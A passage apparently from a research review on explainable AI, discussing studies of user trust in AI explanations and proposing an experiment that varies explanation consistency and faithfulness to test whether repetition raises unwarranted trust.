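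Other studies suggest that trust is a poor guide to quality. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of written answers from a system that looks up documents. One answer in each pair was better by objective standards, but participants didn't always trust it more. In the healthcare comparison by ElShawi and colleagues, the method people trusted most was also not the one that best helped them detect a biased model.

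None of these experiments varied how consistently a method repeats its explanations while holding its faithfulness fixed. Researchers could adapt the design of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) to do this. Each participant in that study sees eight science and mathematics problems, and the AI's answer is wrong on four of them, so trust in a wrong answer is easy to spot. To test the identity axiom, one group could get the same explanation every time they asked about a prediction, and another could get explanations that varied. Half of each group would see faithful explanations, and the other half explanations unrelated to the model. If repetition raised trust in the unrelated explanations as much as in the faithful ones, a high identity score could make a bad method more dangerous.
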